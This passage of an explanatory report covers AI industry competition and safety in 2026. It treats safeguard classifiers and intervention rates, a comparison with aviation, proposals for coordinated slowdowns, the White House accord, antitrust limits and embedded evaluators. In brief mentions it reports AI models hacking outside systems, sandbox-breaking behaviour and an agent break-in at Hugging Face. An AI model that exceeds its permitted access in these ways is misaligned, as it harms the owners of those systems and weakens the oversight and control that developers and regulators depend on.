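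Shareholders could in theory insist on caution, since they lose money if a disaster ruins the company. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, examines how they might do this at Anthropic. An outside investor or group can sue to enforce the terms of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust only if it holds at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and throughout the case. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares wouldn't count towards that threshold. Sharma suggests that boards work out before each launch what a 90-day delay would cost, so that they know whether they can afford one. He also advises companies that buy AI to negotiate a right to be told when a supplier materially changes the protections it has promised.

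### The safeguard changes of September 2026

Customers can punish a company for its safeguards as well as for its product's faults. Anthropic learned this from the classifiers that divert some requests from Fable 5 to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company tuned them conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and they caught some harmless requests. A broad filter is presumably quicker to build than a precise one, so in this case hurrying seems to have made the product more restrictive.

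Developers complained about these interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interventions. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on hacking. The 85% figure probably refers to an earlier change, because Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) had announced a reduction of the same size on 7 August. In November Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests.

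On the same day in September, OpenAI told its customers that it would soon release Astra widely but would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. It also warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* contrasts the two companies' announcements, but the companies were at different stages. OpenAI was about to launch a model with new dangers, as Anthropic had been in June. Since then, Anthropic had received almost three months of complaints it could learn from. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI cared more about safety than Anthropic did.

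It is hard to tell from the number of interventions whether a safeguard has become weaker or more accurate. Suppose 100,000 requests include 100 dangerous ones, and a classifier stops 4,000 requests in all. The developer then reduces interventions by 85%:

| | Before | After, if aim improves | After, if it blocks less of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests stopped | 90 | 90 | 14 |
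| Harmless requests stopped | 3,910 | 510 | 586 |
| All interventions | 4,000 | 600 | 600 |

Honest customers would hardly notice the difference between the last two columns, but the number of dangerous requests that get through would rise from 10 to 86 if the developer blocked less of everything.

For biology, the more likely explanation is that the safeguards became more precise. Anthropic wrote that users would see far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms or laboratory results, which are of little use to someone making a weapon. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company still blocked work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Harmful requests are harder to identify in hacking, since a request to find a flaw in a program can look the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender.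 Anthropic partly avoids this problem by checking who the user is. Organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions, so Anthropic can serve them without loosening Fable for everyone.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). To check this, an outsider would have to send the same dangerous requests to both models and compare how many each one blocked. Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't do this before the September launch because Anthropic hadn't given it early access.

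Customer complaints also push developers towards blocking less. Customers report harmless requests that a classifier has blocked, and each report helps the developer improve the classifier. Someone who gets a dangerous request past it has good reason to keep quiet. A developer that relies on customers to find its mistakes will therefore hear about blocked harmless requests much more often than about dangerous ones that get through, and it has to pay testers to look for the dangerous ones.

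Reducing false alarms can help the public. A biologist who gives up on Claude may switch to an open-weight model with no monitoring. Competition may also have reduced a conflict between privacy and misuse monitoring. Anthropic at first required business customers to let it store their data to look for misuse. In September it introduced a way to monitor their use without storing the data, very similar to one OpenAI had recently previewed. If the new system detects misuse as well as the old one did, customers have gained privacy without putting anyone else at greater risk.

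### What aviation has that AI lacks

Other industries compete hard without racing to make dangerous products. Drug makers also gain from getting to market early, but Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they avoid such a race is that regulation, the industry's own rules, lawsuits and customers together make failures too expensive. Commercial aviation is a useful comparison for AI because its customers can't judge the product either, since passengers can't inspect flight software.

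Airline passengers depend on other people to check that aircraft are safe. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new type of aircraft before airlines can use it to carry passengers. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the regulator and the manufacturer, collects the evidence and publishes the probable cause. Since 1976, pilots and mechanics have been able to report dangerous mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators also study safety data together, and their joint programme reported that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

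The people most likely to die in a plane crash are the airline's own customers and employees, and the airline also loses an expensive aircraft. The industry therefore suffers much of the harm its failures cause, even before anyone sues.

But competition has weakened safety in aviation too. In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. The following summer Boeing learned that American Airlines, one of its most loyal customers, was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but decided to put new engines on its old 737 instead, which was quicker. It also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots, and promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the new 737 MAX required simulator training. Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically, and left it out of the pilots'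 manual. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule for the 737 MAX. Customers made this worse, because airlines could easily see the saving on training but not the danger in the software. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. The crisis cost Boeing about $20 billion, but the market punished the company only after the second crash, when investigators had shown what the two accidents had in common.

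AI developers face fewer of these checks. They can release a model without a licence from the US government, and no independent body has the legal power to seize their records after an accident and publish the cause. An airliner design can stay in service for decades, which gives investigators time to find its faults and manufacturers time to fix them, whereas Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months. Regulators can also ground every aircraft of one type, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

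The biggest difference from aviation is who gets hurt and how often. Aviation learned from many crashes that each killed at most a few hundred people. AI developers can learn similarly from chatbots that give bad advice and agents that delete files, because such failures are common and annoy paying customers. But customers' reactions to a disaster on the scale of a pandemic would come too late to help much.

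## Attempts to slow down together

A developer that slows down alone to prevent a disaster may lose ground to its rivals. In 2026 employees, executives and governments therefore looked for ways to get several developers to slow down at once. They called this pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the basic argument for pacing, which is that developers need time at each stage to make the next stage safe. AI systems may eventually do most of that safety work, but they will also need time to do it.

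### What an agreement has to settle

A joint slowdown needs answers to four questions:

- Whom does it bind?
- What does it measure? "Speed" could mean the computing power spent on training, the abilities of new models, their release dates, or how soon a company uses a new model to build the next one.
- How would the others find out that a member had cheated?
- What happens to developers that stay outside?

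An agreement also needs to give its members a reason to keep it. In the two-company example at the start, hurrying gained a company 2 whatever its rival did. Suppose both agree to test fully, and a company caught hurrying pays a fine. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds 2. If that chance is 50%, the fine must be more than 4, which is 40% of the market. If it is 90%, a fine of just over 2.2 is enough. Nobody has yet introduced such a fine, so the attempts of 2026 rely on companies' good faith or on their fear that rivals will speed up too.

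| Attempt | Whom it binds | What it measures | How others would detect cheating | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nobody | Nothing yet | The signatories want tools for this | An international effort, with US support |
| Amodei's call, September | Nobody | Growth in capability, with no figure | Evaluators inside each company | Common standards among democracies, then talks with authoritarian states |
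| White House accord, September | Six companies, "morally" | Whether safety controls work | Auditors who report to the company's own board | Nothing |
| Amodei's proposals, November | US frontier developers, if they become law | Days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Evaluators and outside testing | US law would not bind developers working abroad |
| US–China talks, September and November | Neither government, on any published terms | Nothing | A channel for AI incidents | Nothing |

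### From a letter to a speed limit

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios. On 28 July employees of several companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by SmarterX. Automated AI development is AI research that AI systems do themselves. The Next Web reported 1,134 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

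The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need "at some point in the future". Supporting the letter therefore required very little of a company. A signature also commits only the person who signs. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival developers' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

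Amodei (2026) went much further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers had to slow the growth of capability now because preventing harm required time as well as money. He was reacting partly to the break-in at Hugging Face. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Amodei feared a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

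*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wrote that they agreed on the need for a slower pace. Altman also told staff that OpenAI was considering slowing its development, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). This was unusually broad support among competitors, but none of them specified a pace. The most concrete promise was to let outside evaluators into Anthropic and OpenAI. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Both might have come out sooner without the September call, but because no pace had been set, nobody can check whether the companies kept to one.

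Amodei made a more measurable proposal in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, described in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

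The wait would slow development most where AI speeds up research most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer takes four months to build a much stronger model and can't start work on its successor until the wait is over. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle from four months to six or seven, which slows development by 33 to 43%. If AI cut the building time to one month, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to three or four months and slow development by 67 to 75%. Even if AI cut the building time to almost nothing, a developer could complete only about four to six cycles a year. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working on the successor with older models during the wait.

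The proposed wait would have required Anthropic to change how it works. Its staff could use Claude Mythos Preview in their own work from 24 February 2026. If the wait had started that day, Anthropic could not have used the model to help build its successor until 25 April, or 25 May under the longer version.

A developer could avoid ever having to wait by making several improvements that each fell just short of "much stronger", unless the law compared each model with the last one that had completed a wait. The rule also limits only how a company uses its model internally. It would not by itself give safety testers more time before a public release, though a company might use the wait for testing.

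### Slowing down alone

Anthropic's share filing helps to explain why Amodei wants a rule that binds everyone. If Mowshowitz is right that the filing's business plan depends on self-improvement, a long wait by Anthropic alone would damage the core of what it sold to investors. In February, the company had also dropped its promise to pause alone. As a public benefit corporation, it can legally give up some profit for its public purpose, so the main obstacle to slowing down alone is commercial.

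In a version of its prospectus that leaked in September, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dave Karpf, who has spent years criticising technology executives' manifestos, doubts that the company gives up much by issuing such warnings. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Amodei had not delayed the share sale despite his worries.

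Altman delayed OpenAI's initial public offering, saying the company would not go public until it could "make confident safety decisions". A private company doesn't face daily pressure from the stock market, so staying private might give OpenAI more freedom to hold a model back. But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect growth.

### The White House accord

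President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia signed for their companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

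Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
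3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

These layers address a real weakness. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have made the executives act. But the committee would still consist of company directors, and the company would choose its own auditor.

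The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. It might gain some legal force indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, which could include a signatory that falsely claimed to have audits. But a company could comply fully and still train and release models as fast as it liked, which is why Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race.

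The accord also leaves out important competitors. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. Their absence matters less for an agreement about audits than for one about speed, since a company can improve its controls whether or not its rivals do. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text mentions possible future laws. Those meetings could produce something stronger, but the companies would have to be careful about what they discussed.

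### Why rivals can't simply agree on a speed

US competition law makes the most direct solution, an agreement between developers to slow down, risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or jointly limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. For others, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back better models for three months, their subscribers would pay the same price for weaker products. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause Anthropic had suggested.

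Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers whose members refused to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law, and that arguments for less competition in a particular industry should be made to Congress.

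Courts and regulators have reason to be suspicious of companies that slow down together. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American car makers of using a joint research arrangement to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial. A joint slowdown in AI would instead aim to increase safety, but companies could also use safety talks to protect their profits, and a court would have to distinguish between the two.

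On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will probably need more evidence than posts such as Altman's "I agree with Dario", because agreeing with an argument is different from agreeing to delay a product. US courts also generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would reduce competition. Private promises between the companies about release dates would be much harder to defend.

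Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions make sense for different kinds of co-operation, because companies can already do a good deal together without agreeing on speed:

| Usually safe to share | Risky to share or agree on |
|---|---|
| Methods for testing dangerous abilities | Abilities of unannounced models |
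| Software flaws and new ways around safeguards | Future release dates |
| Reports on past accidents | Planned training runs |
| Safety research | Prices and plans for particular customers |
| Joint proposals for legislation | A promise to wait if the others wait |

The left column covers the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025. Companies can also register joint research projects with the US government, which limits what they would have to pay if they lost an antitrust case. Each company may also decide by itself to slow down and tell the public. But the kind of pacing Fudenberg and Koh describe depends on learning quickly when a rival speeds up, and the facts most useful for detecting this are in the right column.

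Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for a waiver a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Under an existing procedure, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it expects to object.

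Guidance is easier to withdraw than an exemption if companies abuse it, but it doesn't stop private lawsuits. The subscribers could have sued even if the Justice Department had approved of everything the four companies did, and companies that lose such cases may have to pay three times the damage. A real agreement on speed would need an exemption from Congress. It would be simpler for Congress to impose the limit itself, because the companies would then not need to agree on anything.

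### Evaluators as go-betweens

Outside evaluators who work within a company can check whether it is holding back, without revealing its plans to a rival. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two develop methods for studying what happens inside AI models.

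If OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly adopted Amodei's 60-day wait, METR could check each company's records of when employees and automated agents first used a new model for research. It could then publish one sentence saying whether the company had waited. Each company would learn whether the other had kept its word, without learning what the other was building. METR works inside both companies, so it could apply the same definition of "much stronger" to each.

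Courts can treat rivals who coordinate through a common partner as if they had dealt with each other directly. If METR told OpenAI what Anthropic planned to train next, METR might become the go-between in an unlawful agreement. To avoid this, METR would have to publish the result for everyone rather than pass private messages.

The lead a company can gain by cheating depends heavily on how quickly evaluators report it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that can hide its progress for three months gains a secret lead of one and a half months. If an evaluator notices and reports the cheating within two weeks, the lead shrinks to one week. If the company can then delay the report by another six weeks, the lead grows to four weeks.

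Current arrangements limit what outside evaluators can examine and publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's evaluators each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A rival would therefore want to know whether an evaluator's scope included training runs, and whether a redaction had removed anything that affected the evaluator's conclusion. Evaluators could answer the second question in every report.

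Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Karpf objects that bank examiners are effective because the government can punish the bank. METR is almost the reverse of a bank examiner, since it can publish much of what it finds but can't fine anyone. Publication may hurt a company that sells itself as trustworthy, but evaluators still depend on the companies' goodwill for access. Legislation of the kind Amodei proposed in November could make access compulsory and leave punishment to the government, which would answer much of Karpf's criticism.

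### Whether China would stop

The most common objection to a US slowdown is that Chinese developers would carry on and take the lead. Whether they could take the lead depends on how far ahead the United States is, how long the slowdown lasts, and how much Chinese developers learn from American models.

Suppose US developers are eight months ahead and drop to half speed for a year. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead shrinks to two months. But if a third of Chinese progress depends on copying US models (distillation), and slows down with them, the lead shrinks only to four months. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured distillation's contribution well enough to replace them. Still, the example shows that the United States could slow down without China for a limited time and stay ahead, but not indefinitely.

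Part of Anthropic's approach is to slow China down without its consent. Berkowitz reported that after Amodei's September essay, Sarah Heck, the company's policy chief, called on the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. Blocking these sales would make a US slowdown safer for US companies, but it would also give China less reason to trust an American proposal to slow down together and more reason to build its own chips.

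The United States and China have started to talk about AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

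None of this limits the speed of development. An incident channel could still be useful if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because the first government could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. It might also get officials used to exchanging facts about AI, which any agreement on speed would require. The claim that China would refuse such an agreement is only a prediction, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is determined to race to superintelligence at all. But the talks have produced no published terms, so an American company can't rely on them when planning a long pause.

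### Who gains from a slowdown

Rules can also protect the companies that already lead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this criticism when Amodei proposed compulsory testing in June. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) covers the August round of criticism, in which Sacks compared the idea to the state offices that license American drivers. In September, venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for a policy that would "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Sacks called the November proposals "regulatory capture" (rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control), according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

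Small companies have reason to worry. An audit that cost $50 million would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $100 million. Small developers may also have less say in the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they were unhappy with the White House's unpublished testing framework, which officials had discussed with the major companies.

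If a law exempted small companies, some of them might catch up and become the careless rivals that everybody else fears. It would be better for the rules to depend on what a model can do than on who built it. A start-up selling a weak model would then have no extra costs, and one that reached the frontier would have to follow the same rules as Anthropic.

The charge of capture also fits some rules better than others. A licence required before any training would mainly hurt newcomers, whereas Amodei's wait would mainly hurt the company with the strongest internal model, which could easily be his own. But a rule that slowed everyone equally would help preserve companies' current positions, and Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning. Karpf accepts Amodei's argument that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the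 industry regulate itself. Legislators who suspect self-interest therefore have good reason to write the rules themselves rather than have none.

Other critics think the race is overstated. Customers can switch suppliers, second place can be profitable, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer without any agreement. If companies already have enough reason to be careful, a speed limit would mostly delay useful products. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes the harm from such delays seriously. But the summer pauses lasted only weeks, so they don't show that a company would hold back for longer while a rival gained on it. More than a thousand employees of these companies thought the danger serious enough to sign the July letter, even though many of them presumably own shares that would gain from rapid progress.

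People on both sides could support the letter's actual request. If the race turns out to be mild, governments will have spent some money on unneeded tools for verifying restraint. If it turns out to be severe, they will need those tools and won't be able to build them in a few weeks. Mowshowitz also argues that without groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means.
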